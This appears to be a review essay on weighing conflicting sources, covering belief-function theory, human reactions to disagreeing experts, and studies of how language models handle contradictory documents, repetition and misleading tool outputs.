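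Copying can also create a false majority. If the clerk and the clerk's assistant say the shipment arrived and the driver says it didn't, arrival is 90% likely when the three reports are independent. If the assistant is just repeating the clerk, the evidence is evenly balanced and the chance is 50%. A language model has the same problem when a search returns several articles based on one press release. Counting the articles gives the wrong answer unless the model first works out where each one got its facts.

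Disagreement tells a judge a little about where sources came from, because two documents that give different figures can't both be faithful copies of one original. Agreement is harder to interpret, since it could mean that both sources are right or that they share an origin. Merdes and colleagues note that simulations of large social networks usually treat reports from people who talk to each other as independent, partly because tracking the connections takes too much computing power.

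### Keeping ignorance apart from conflict

A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in the 1960s and 1970s that distinguishes these cases. Its **belief functions** let a judge assign weight to a set of answers without dividing that weight among the individual answers. A judge with no evidence assigns all the weight to "yes or no", without committing to either.

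Suppose there is an 80% chance that the clerk is trustworthy, and otherwise the clerk's report is worthless. A "yes" from the clerk puts 80% of the weight on "yes" and leaves 20% on "yes or no". None of the weight goes to "no", because a worthless report isn't evidence for the opposite.

Now the driver, who is equally trustworthy, says no. Dempster's rule combines the reports by multiplying their weights. Before their answers are compared, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both are trustworthy. Their contradiction rules this out, so the 64% measures the conflict. The 16% chance that only the clerk is trustworthy supports "yes", and the 16% chance that only the driver is trustworthy supports "no". The remaining 4%, the chance that neither is trustworthy, stays uncommitted. The rule then discards the 64% and scales up the rest to make 100%.

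| | No reports | Clerk says yes | Clerk says yes, driver says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for "yes" | 0% | 80% | 44% |
| Support for "no" | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Uncommitted | 100% | 20% | 11% |
| Conflict, before rescaling | 0% | 0% | 64% |

Haenni and Hartmann use the uncommitted weight to measure ignorance and the discarded weight to measure conflict between the sources. These two measures resemble graded versions of Belnap's "neither" and "both".

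The rescaling in Dempster's rule can go badly wrong. In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh imagined two doctors examining the same patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a 1% chance of a brain tumor. The other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance of a tumor. The tumor is the only diagnosis both consider possible, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The rule discards the other 99.99% as conflict and scales the tumor's weight up to 100%, although both doctors thought a tumor very unlikely.

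Defenders of the rule reply that the problem lies in the doctors' opinions. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no chance, and the second did the same with meningitis. If both were right to do so, only a tumor is left. Multiplying the doctors' opinions as ordinary probabilities gives the same answer, so the problem isn't specific to belief functions. It disappears if both doctors are slightly less certain. If each moves one percentage point from the favored diagnosis to the one they had ruled out, the combined chance of a tumor falls to 0.5%.

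Shafer proposed discounting the sources. If there is a 10% chance that a doctor's opinion is worthless, 10% of that doctor's weight goes to "any of the three". Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager moved the conflicting weight to "any of the three" instead of discarding it. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assigned it to the diagnoses in dispute, so that most of it supports "meningitis or concussion".

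| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumor | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Same rule, no diagnosis ruled out | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Same rule, each doctor discounted by 10% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Yager's rule | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.99%, mostly "meningitis or concussion" |

I think the defenders are right that the absurd diagnosis comes from giving a live possibility a chance of exactly zero, which nobody should do. Discounting is a sensible way to prevent that. Yager's rule avoids the absurd diagnosis but turns the conflict into ignorance, which loses the distinction the theory was meant to keep. Dubois and Prade's answer is closer to what a sensible colleague would conclude, that one of the doctors is probably right and the patient needs another test. Whichever rule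 is used, a conflict of 99.99% is a sign that an assumption has failed, and readers can't see it if a program prints only the final diagnosis.

### How people react to conflicting advice

Psychologists have mostly compared conflict with imprecision, where the sources agree on a range, rather than with silence. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, explains that imprecision can arise from a single message, whereas conflict requires more than one. Two forecasters are imprecise if they both put the chance of rain at 30% to 50%, but they conflict if one puts it at 30% and the other at 50%.

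Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, reported three studies in which people generally preferred two imprecise but agreeing messages over two precise but conflicting ones, even when the sources were equally believable and the information was equivalent. People also thought the conflicting sources were less credible. Smithson suggested that this is because conflict makes people suspicious of the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one source.

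The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good, but people split almost evenly when it was bad. They tended to prefer conflict when a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely. Their ratings of the sources' credibility didn't shift in the same way, so preferring conflict and trusting the sources seem to be separate reactions.

In a later survey, reported in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson (2013) asked 395 adults to compare two pairs of experts. In one version, both experts in the first pair forecast 2 to 6 degrees of global warming by 2040, while in the second pair one forecast 2 degrees and the other 6. The disagreeing pair made 60% of people feel more uncertain than the agreeing pair did. That answer is defensible, because if one of the disagreeing experts is right, warming will be either 2 or 6 degrees, which is a wider spread than a range whose middle values are just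 as likely as its ends.

Professionals who price risk show a weaker and less consistent effect. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 French actuaries, who charged more when estimates of a risk conflicted than when they were imprecise. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, then tested this with 80 people working for US insurers. Each imagined insuring 1,000 homes against a disaster that would cost $100,000 per damaged home, and set the lowest yearly premium they would accept before administrative costs. Two modeling firms either agreed that the yearly risk was 1%, agreed that it was between 0.5% and 2%, or disagreed, with one firm confident of 0.5% and the other of 2%.

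| Hazard | Firms agree on 1% | Firms agree on a range | Firms disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

These are average premiums for a one-year contract (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers). Overall, insurers charged 4.5% more for conflict than for imprecision, a difference small enough to be chance. For fire, they charged 8.3% less. The larger jump from the first column to the other two may come from averaging rather than an aversion to uncertainty. An insurer who averages 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which raises the expected loss per home by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. The average premium rose by about the same percentage when the firms agreed on a range.

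The insurers' opinions of the firms are more revealing. For fire, all the insurers rated the firms competent when they agreed on a precise figure, 79% when they agreed on a range, and 60% when they disagreed. For hurricanes, the figures were 66%, 80% and 69%, and about half the insurers thought it unusual for two firms to agree on a precise figure. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect agreement about house fires, for which they have plenty of data, but not about hurricanes. That fits the calculation above, in which disagreement counts against sources only where good ones would usually agree.

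*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) reports a more recent experiment, in which 470 adults were asked to imagine running an art gallery. Pairs of experts had examined two collections of 20 works, some of them forgeries. One pair might agree that between 8 and 12 were genuine, while in the other pair one expert said 8 and the other said 12. Asked which pair they would hire again, 65% chose the pair that agreed on a range. This fell to 57% when they saw the verdict on each work instead of a summary.

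It is reasonable to prefer rehiring the imprecise pair, since a disagreement shows that at least one expert made mistakes, while experts who call a work "undetermined" have made none. But when participants chose which collection to hang, about nine times in ten they favored the one examined by the experts they preferred. That is harder to justify, because the midpoint estimate was the same for both collections and participants' own estimates weren't clearly lower when the experts disagreed.

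A second experiment, with weather forecasts, shows a plainer mistake. Some companies issued unclear forecasts, and others reported that their own models disagreed. Both kinds of company issued the same number of clear forecasts and were right equally often. Yet after seeing the actual weather, participants judged the unclear company more accurate, by estimated odds of almost 7 to 1. Participants' pay did not depend on their choices in either experiment, so people might be more careful with money at stake.

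People's dislike of conflicting evidence seems to be separate from their dislike of imprecise evidence, rather than a stronger form of it. Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, gave people simple gambles during brain scans. Participants were more averse to conflict than to imprecision on average, but how much a person disliked one didn't predict how much they disliked the other. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025) proposes that conflict causes two kinds of doubt, one about the facts and one about the sources. A Bayesian judge likewise has to revise beliefs about both.

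The aversion can also vanish when people don't see the alternatives side by side. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, in *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, offered 240 people gambles described by two sources. In an imprecise gamble, for example, both sources said the chance of winning was between 25% and 75%, while in a conflicting gamble one said 25% and the other 75%. If the sources are equally credible and every chance within the range is equally likely, both gambles have a 50% chance of winning, so neither is better. When people had to choose between the two, they picked the conflicting gamble only 22% of the time. But when each was offered against a sure $5, they took the conflicting gamble slightly more often than the imprecise one. This reversal appeared in 82.7% of participants. If people disliked conflict because of what it implied about their chance of winning, their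 preference wouldn't depend on what else was on offer.

Dan and colleagues think that people who see a conflict on its own assume the truth lies somewhere between the two sources. A reader who learns only that the sheets give $40 million and $46 million may settle on $43 million, a figure that appears in neither. To prevent this, Dan and colleagues recommend stating explicitly that one source or the other is correct.

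## When sources disagree, which one does a model believe?

Models don't consistently favor one kind of source. A model's choice depends on the task, the probability it already assigned to each answer, and the format, order and repetition of the evidence. A careful judge would also consider some of these factors, but others have nothing to do with which source is right.

### Learned knowledge against a document

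Researchers first tested models with passages that contradicted what the models had learned. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models often gave the learned answer anyway, especially when the passage involved familiar names. Later models seemed easier to persuade. In 2023, Xie and colleagues reported that models often changed their answers when the contrary evidence was convincing. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou found that models replaced correct answers with wrong retrieved ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when they had been confident in their original answer or when the wrong answer was far-fetched.

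Sun and colleagues think these findings only seem to clash. Most of the earlier studies asked questions about a passage, a task in which the model should follow the text. Sun and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed the task. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage in one version, answer from the passage alone in another, and ignore the passage and answer from its learned knowledge in a third.

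They also varied how believable the passage was. If a model had learned that boulders carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might be that the gravity of Mars formed them, while an implausible one was that an alien dance party did.

When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its learned answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and only 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When it had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its learned answer. A researcher would conclude that the model relies too much on the passage after running only the first test, but too little after running only the second. Conflict hardly affected the model's ability to copy a sentence.

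Both results are errors because the instructions specified which source to use. Trusting a plausible passage more than an absurd one would be sensible if the task were to decide what is true. Stronger or weaker instructions changed the overall scores but not the pattern.

### How sure the model already was

Bayes' rule gives full weight to what a judge believed before a report came in. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. Their study covers twelve models and eight subjects, but the main measurements come from nine models doing arithmetic. For a problem such as 4 × 28 + 15, they first recorded how likely the model considered each possible answer. They then showed it a value, such as a calculator's report of 137 (the right answer is 127), and measured again. For any two answers, the result roughly follows this rule:

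odds after the report = (odds before the report)^w × effect of the report

Bayes' rule gives a model's prior odds a weight, w, of 1, but in the nine models w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model assigns its own answer 16 times the probability of the calculator's. With a weight in that range, it acts as if the ratio were only about 2 to 6, and then adjusts further for the calculator's report.

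The weight was also lower in every model when the value came from a tool than when it came from a user. For Gemma-4-E4B it fell to zero with a tool, so the model's earlier preference between the answers no longer counted. The extra trust a calculator deserves over a person's guess belongs in the last term of the rule and doesn't justify discarding what the model had already worked out.

This makes wrong reports harmful to a capable model. On problems that a model always solved unaided, a wrong value close to the right one cut accuracy from 100% to about 41%. On problems it almost never solved, the same kind of wrong value raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably because a close value is still a useful hint. A second opinion can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, even if it is equally reliable in both cases.

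Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that matched their own typical mistakes. Gemma-4-31B accepted its most common wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with 6% for other wrong values about as far from the truth. Some of this is reasonable, since an answer that already seemed likely needs less evidence. But it is dangerous when the report comes from a similar model that makes the same mistakes, because the agreement looks like confirmation even though both errors may have the same cause.

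### Repetition

A paraphrase repeats existing evidence, so it should count for much less than an independent report. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models give paraphrases less weight. Its dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents supporting one side or the other.

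For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that all contradicted its original answer. The passages were either separate documents or paraphrases of a single document.

| Model | Changed its answer after separate documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
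| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than separate documents did in all four models. With only one or two passages, though, separate documents changed more of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and paraphrases overtook them as the number of passages grew.

The gaps are modest for a sample of 200 questions, and the comparison is imperfect. The paraphrases may be clearer than the paragraphs taken from web pages because a language model wrote them. Three quarters of the documents in GroupQA also offer only weak support for their side. Still, a model would be wrong even to give the paraphrases and the web paragraphs equal weight.

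Repeating a passage can also sway a model more than adding an explanation. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that matched their learned answer and another that plausibly contradicted it. The models were supposed to report both answers. Among the responses that failed to do so, 23.1% gave only the contradicting answer. Repeating the contradicting passage reduced the total number of errors but raised this share to 48.1%. Adding an explanation of about the same length instead left the share nearly unchanged, at 23.2%.

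In the arithmetic tests, however, Kawada and Kellis found that models largely discounted an identical second message. Exact repetition alone can't explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues also repeated their passages unchanged. Models may recognize copies of a short calculator message more easily than copies of a long passage, but neither study tested this.

Repetition can outweigh a source's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used invented sources in *Whose Facts Win?* to find out which kinds of source models prefer when documents disagree. Repeating a claim from a less credible source was enough to reverse those preferences. They also developed a method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

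A model can recognize that two documents share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked which of two other papers came from a different trial, the model chose correctly in all ten attempts. But when it had to assess the evidence as a whole, it counted a later paper about STRIVE as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

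GPT-5.5 did exactly the same with papers on asthma and kidney disease. That is still only three cases, since the repeated attempts used the same papers. In two further cases, it made the mistake in four of five attempts, but in none when it was told to group the papers by trial. Systematic reviewers of medical research already treat the trial, not the paper, as the unit of evidence.

### Relevance and credibility

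When two web pages disagree, a model may favor the one that matches the question more closely. Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein tested this in 2024 with ConflictingQA, a set of contested questions paired with pages on both sides. They found that relevance to the question had a large effect, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little.

Relevance is a good reason to read a page, but it is weak evidence that the page is true. A page that repeats the question in its heading is no more likely to be true than one that answers it in the fourth paragraph. References are better evidence that a page is true, although a false page can have them too.

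The publisher's reliability should matter more. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, called CONFACT, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. One claim in the test is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returns opposing accounts from the BBC and from Iran's Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating site considers unreliable. The larger part of the test has 611 claims for which GPT-4 found search results on both sides.

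Accuracy is misleading here because about 80% of the claims are false. Taking a majority vote across passages was right about 80% of the time, no better than always answering "no". Ge and colleagues therefore also report a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to true and false claims. The majority vote scored about 46. Llama 3.1 scored 66.1 when it answered directly and 68.0 when it also had expert descriptions of the publishers. The descriptions raised Mistral's score from 70.8 to 73.1.

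These gains are small. Ge and colleagues describe the improvement for Llama 3.1 as 10 points, but comparing the same type of prompt with and without descriptions shows a gain of about 3 points at most. Either the models made little use of the information, or a publisher's general reputation is a weak guide to a single article. The task is also hard for people. Four researchers who tried some of the claims were right about half the time, with or without the expert descriptions, and often answered "unsure".

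Credibility ratings are more useful for labeling the passages a model reads than for choosing them. Choosing passages by credibility can make the model perform worse. When Ge and colleagues ranked passages partly by the publisher's rating, Llama 3.1's score fell from 66.1 to 62.8. A trustworthy publisher may have nothing useful on the claim, and dropping a dubious page can remove a contrast that would help the model recognize a falsehood.

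### The form of the evidence

A model can receive the same fact as a paragraph or as an entry in a knowledge graph, a database of short statements that each link two things. An entry might link Richard Nixon to New York City as his place of death. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, gave 12 models both kinds of evidence for 802 questions that could be answered from either one. They then replaced the facts in one source with false ones and warned the models that the sources might conflict.

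| Model | Sources agree | False text, true database entry | False database entry, true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 51.9% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 46.6% | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 52.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 52.4% | 7.6% |

The figures measure how often a model gave exactly the right answer. All 12 models did worse when the database entry was false than when the text was false, so they relied more on the database.

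The scores understate how well the models did, because a response that listed both answers counted as wrong. Unless the model already knew the fact, listing both was the best it could do. But this scoring rule applied whichever source was false, so it doesn't explain why false database entries lowered the scores more.

Reasoning step by step made the models favor text more. It helped 11 of the 12 models when the database entry was false, but some weaker models did worse when the text was false. In the Nixon example, the text falsely gave Los Angeles as the place of death. GPT-4o first listed both cities. When it reasoned step by step, it chose only Los Angeles because it judged the text more detailed.

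Detail used to be better evidence than it is now. Inventing a detailed account takes a person some work and risks a mistake that a reader could catch, whereas a language model can write such an account in seconds. A language model wrote the false passages in this study.

Zhao and colleagues also asked models to list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. This raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the database entry was false, but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was false. The method mostly evened out the model's preference between the two sources, and did much less to help it find the true one.

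Small changes in wording also affect whether a model accepts a claim. In the arithmetic tests, Kawada and Kellis had a user present a wrong value with either "my calculator showed" or "I believe the answer is". Models accepted the value more often with the calculator wording, typically by about 18 percentage points. A real calculator result deserves extra trust, but anyone can type those words, so a system that needs to know where a value came from should record its source separately from the text.

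### Order

Experiments show that the order of evidence affects a model's answer, but they differ on which position has more influence. In Naphade's tests, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came before the opposing one. Kawada and Kellis, however, found that later messages had more influence in arithmetic.

The effect of order also varies between models on the same task. Zhao and colleagues gave models a false passage and a true database entry. Open-Mistral-7B scored about 8 points higher when the correct evidence came first, while Llama-3.1-8B scored about 9 points lower. The scores of GPT-5.1 and o3-mini changed by less than a point. On health questions, small models also changed many of their answers when Han and colleagues swapped the order of the documents.

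A reader might have some reason to trust the first document if a search engine had ranked it best. But in these experiments the researchers set the order themselves, so any effect of order on the answer was an error. Because the effect sometimes favors earlier documents and sometimes later ones, putting the best source first or last isn't a dependable fix. Asking the question with the documents in both orders is safer, since a change in the answer is a warning that the evidence hasn't settled it.

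### Adding a dissenting document

Naphade reran the repetition experiment, but gave each model one document on each side before adding more. The models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and changed them much less often. Llama-3.1-70B also began to respond more to separate documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain conditions.

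This is encouraging, but the questions are contested and have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether a model was right to keep its answer.

*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested models on health questions with known answers. Documents written to mislead could bring a model's agreement with those answers close to zero. Adding even one helpful document to an otherwise misleading set substantially improved the answers, which is another reason not to hide conflicting sources from a model.

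The thesis also tested five models on scientific claims and news rumors. The models often reversed their verdicts when the document they read took the opposite position. A reversal is reasonable if the document is the only evidence and comes from a good source. But in the health tests, reliable and unreliable documents both strongly influenced the answers, which suggests that the models often just followed whatever position they read.

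### Biased Bayesian observers

The most favorable evidence comes from models that read both text and images. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested four small models on images paired with passages that supported different answers. A photograph might show a clear blue sky while the passage called it overcast and gray. The researchers then blurred the image or replaced some of the passage's words with random ones. As one source became less readable, the models shifted gradually toward the other, as a careful judge would.

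A Bayesian observer combines prior odds and evidence as the shopkeeper did. A biased one does the same calculation but gives some kinds of evidence too much or too little weight:

odds for the passage's answer = prior odds × (text evidence)^a × (image evidence)^b

An unbiased observer has a and b equal to 1. Suppose the passage alone makes gray 9 times as likely as blue, the image alone makes blue 9 times as likely as gray, and the two colors were equally likely beforehand. An unbiased observer then gives each color a probability of 50%. An observer with a equal to 0.6 and b equal to 1 gives blue a probability of about 71%.

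Barua and colleagues measured the strength of each source by showing it to the model alone, then fitted the two weights. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences on new examples in which both sources were damaged. An unbiased version explained 48% to 72%, and a rule of following whichever source left the model more confident explained 45% to 61%. The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers switched to blacking out parts of the image and weakening the passage's support for its answer.

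This helps to explain an earlier report that such models have "blind faith in text". Before any damage, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image, because a passage states the answer while an image needs interpreting. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two thirds of the weight it gave images. On scanned documents, the text was 1.44 times as strong, so the image came out slightly ahead after weighting. On everyday scenes, the text was 2.88 times as strong, so it won easily despite its lower weight.

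Barua and colleagues don't claim that the models are rational, and because neither answer counted as correct, the study can't show whether the weights were justified. The formula also treats the two sources as independent, so it wouldn't suit documents that copy one another. The study measured only the preference between two answers, and a model could weigh the evidence well without ever mentioning that the sources conflicted.

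The results also differ partly from those of the arithmetic tests. Three of the four models gave prior beliefs close to their full weight, whereas every model Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic gave them too little. How much weight a model gives its prior beliefs seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

### Following an answer the model can reject

Models sometimes adopt an answer that they would reject if asked to check it. Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values has to satisfy a list of conditions. The puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. With room to work through the conditions, Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution it was asked to judge. When it had to solve the puzzles with the same invalid solutions in view, it adopted all of them. All twelve models tested adopted at least 93% of the invalid solutions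 they were shown.

This resembles the tax cases, where models flagged most contradictions when checking the facts but rarely abstained when calculating the tax. It also means source credibility is only part of the problem, because these models could have tested the solution themselves without knowing whether it came from an expert or a stranger.

Longer reasoning can help a model avoid adopting wrong answers, but most models did little reasoning. On a set of physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models typically used 33 or fewer of the 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) available for it. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer at once, 45% when its reasoning was relatively short, and 21% when it was long.

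Models can't reliably tell us which source swayed them. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then checked by removing each one in turn. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with the roughly 11% expected from guessing among about nine documents per question. Removing documents one at a time takes longer than asking the model, but it measures their influence directly.

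## Why do models so often pass over a contradiction?

The best-supported explanation is that a model can finish its task despite a contradiction, which it usually can't do when information is missing, so nothing prompts it to check the evidence. Small models also seem to detect some conflicts internally without mentioning them, though it's unclear how far this applies to the largest models. Longer texts and the model's learned knowledge may worsen the problem, but neither is needed to cause it, because models pass over contradictions even in short texts about invented people.

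In *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı (2026) uses the title term for this problem and contrasts it with hallucination, in which nothing in the context supports the answer. In conflict blindness, part of the context supports the answer, so a reader who checks only that part will find nothing wrong.

Each explanation makes a prediction that experiments can check. More than one may be true.

| Explanation | Prediction |
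|---|---|
| A contradiction doesn't stop the work | Models also miss gaps that leave the task doable |
| Comparing many inputs is hard | Models miss more contradictions as the text gets longer, even when asked to look |
| Learned knowledge breaks the tie | Models report more conflicts about facts they never learned |
| Models notice but don't say so | The written reasoning or internal activity shows a conflict that the answer omits |

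### A contradiction doesn't stop the work

Shi and colleagues examined 3,695 failed answers to AIDABench-QA questions. In 74.8% of them, the model gave an unsupported answer without indicating any problem. In the rest, it recognized that the evidence was insufficient but answered anyway, exhausted its analysis, or returned nothing usable. They suggest that models have a "path-following bias", meaning that once a model finds a series of steps that runs, it tends to keep computing instead of checking whether the evidence still justifies those steps.

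This would explain why models more often catch deleted columns, which make their code fail, than a second value for the same fact, which causes no error.

If this is right, how a model responds to a fault should depend more on whether it can continue the work than on whether the fault is a gap or a contradiction. The spreadsheets with deleted headings and the contradictory tax cases both fit this explanation, because models could still do a calculation and usually did.

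Path-following explains why a model doesn't generally stop to look for problems, but not which problems it checks for anyway. Like conflicting values, blank cells don't usually stop a calculation, but models refused far more often over blanks, perhaps because counting blanks is routine.

The 74.8% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. It combines deletions and conflicts, and only about 36% of the failures were on conflict questions. It measures only what models told the user, and they may have noticed problems they didn't mention.

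An experiment on conflict between reasoning and evidence, rather than between two documents, supports the idea more directly. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave three models a piece of written reasoning that ended in one conclusion, along with edited evidence that supported another. The models followed the evidence 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points more often when they answered in a separate call than when they continued directly from the reasoning. Reasoning afresh corrected an outdated conclusion far more reliably than an instruction to verify it. These results show that models tend to continue a line of reasoning once it has begun.

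### Comparing many inputs

To find a contradiction, a model has to compare two things that may each look fine alone, whereas it can find a gap by looking for one thing and not finding it. Ten documents make 45 pairs to compare, and 20 make 190. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) points out that some contradictions involve three documents, and 20 documents make 1,140 sets of three.

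In one of their examples, the Smith family always vacations somewhere tropical in winter, the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter, and the family takes only one vacation a year. No two of these statements contradict each other, but all three together are meant to. Two expert annotators spotted a conflict in only 17 of 40 such sets, compared with 84 of 100 simpler contradictions. They may have been right to see no conflict in some of the sets, since a family that lives near a ski slope can ski without going on vacation.

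Language models process their whole context together, so the number of pairs measures how much there is to compare, not how many separate steps a model takes. That number alone doesn't show whether longer contexts make models overlook more conflicts.

*Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) describes an experiment that hid three incompatible answers in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. One question was about the capital of Xaltruvia, an invented place, which the text gave as Fyrundell, Zequarith and Dralveth in different sentences. The researchers tried 1,764 arrangements, changing the order, spacing and number of repetitions. On average, the ten models in the full experiment gave a single name 82.6% of the time, mentioned more than one name 14.2% of the time, and declined to answer 3.1% of the time. Gemma-2-9B gave a single name in 98.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-32B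 in 64.6%.

Two stronger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently detected the contradiction in a trial of 50 texts and usually refused to commit to one answer, so Kurfalı and Östling left them out of the full experiment. Because the study used only one text length and its prompt ended with "Answer:", which invites a short reply, it can't show that text length was the cause.

In a follow-up, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) varied the length of the text. They inserted conflicting names into news articles in five languages, for example two different names for the original singer of an invented band. Each model answered 2,400 questions at each length. The table shows how often five of the 12 models gave both names or neither.

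| Model | Both names, 1,000 words | Both names, 25,000 words | Neither name, 1,000 words | Neither name, 25,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 178 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 2 | 9 | 773 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | 0 | 32 | 1,316 |

Text length does not seem to be the main reason models pass over a contradiction. Across all 12 models, only 0.3% of answers gave both names even at 1,000 words, compared with 0.1% at 25,000. The extra text mostly made some of the weaker models lose track of both names.

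These rates probably understate what the models could do. The prompt asked for "only the full name", and the reasoning models ran on their lowest effort setting. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the name-only instruction in a smaller set of tests, models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. Some pairs were also not strict contradictions, since a company can have two chief executives in succession, but an open-ended answer should still have mentioned both.

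Adding a little consistent material doesn't seem to stop a model from finding a contradiction when it is looking for one. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model checking new passages for contradictions found 85.3% of those that appeared alone and 84.3% of those that appeared among five consistent claims. But *CLASH* (2026), a study of contradictions in policy documents, cites an earlier finding that models often miss contradictions in longer texts. Length may matter more when a model has to search a whole document for any contradiction than when a question directs it to the relevant facts.

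The number of pairs of passages to compare is a practical problem for large collections. To save time, the system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares only passages that look similar. In a test on real contradictions from Wikipedia, about 16% of the pairs fell below the similarity cut-off, so the model would never have compared them.

### When models are asked to look

If models passed over contradictions because they couldn't recognize them, they would also miss them when asked directly. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ECON* by showing models two passages and asking whether the passages conflicted. In one pair, the passages named different zoos as the one that opened in Dubai in 1967. For paragraph-length passages, the table gives the share of real conflicts that each model found and, in the last column, the share of its reported conflicts that were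 real.

| Model | Conflicts found, single sentences | Conflicts found, paragraphs | Reports that were right, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 73.4% | 74.6% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.5% | 74.4% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4 | 65.6% | 71.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.4% | 24.3% | 95.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 22.9% | 22.5% | 99.5% |

These models are old, but their pattern of errors is still useful. They rarely raised false alarms, but even the better ones missed about 30% of the conflicts. Longer passages didn't make the task harder for most of them. Some of the misses may not be the models' mistakes, because human annotators disagreed with the answer key on 8% of the 200 pairs checked.

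Later studies found similar rates on harder material. The model in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found 67.4% of the Wikipedia contradictions. It found 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that required reasoning. According to Östling and Kurfalı, Lovering and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models found about 60% of contradictions planted in long texts. When those models searched for contradictions that were already in documents, only about half of their reports were correct.

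Failure to recognize contradictions explains some of the cases where models pass over them, but not most. The clearest comparison is still the tax study, where the same models caught far more contradictions when checking the facts than when calculating the tax.

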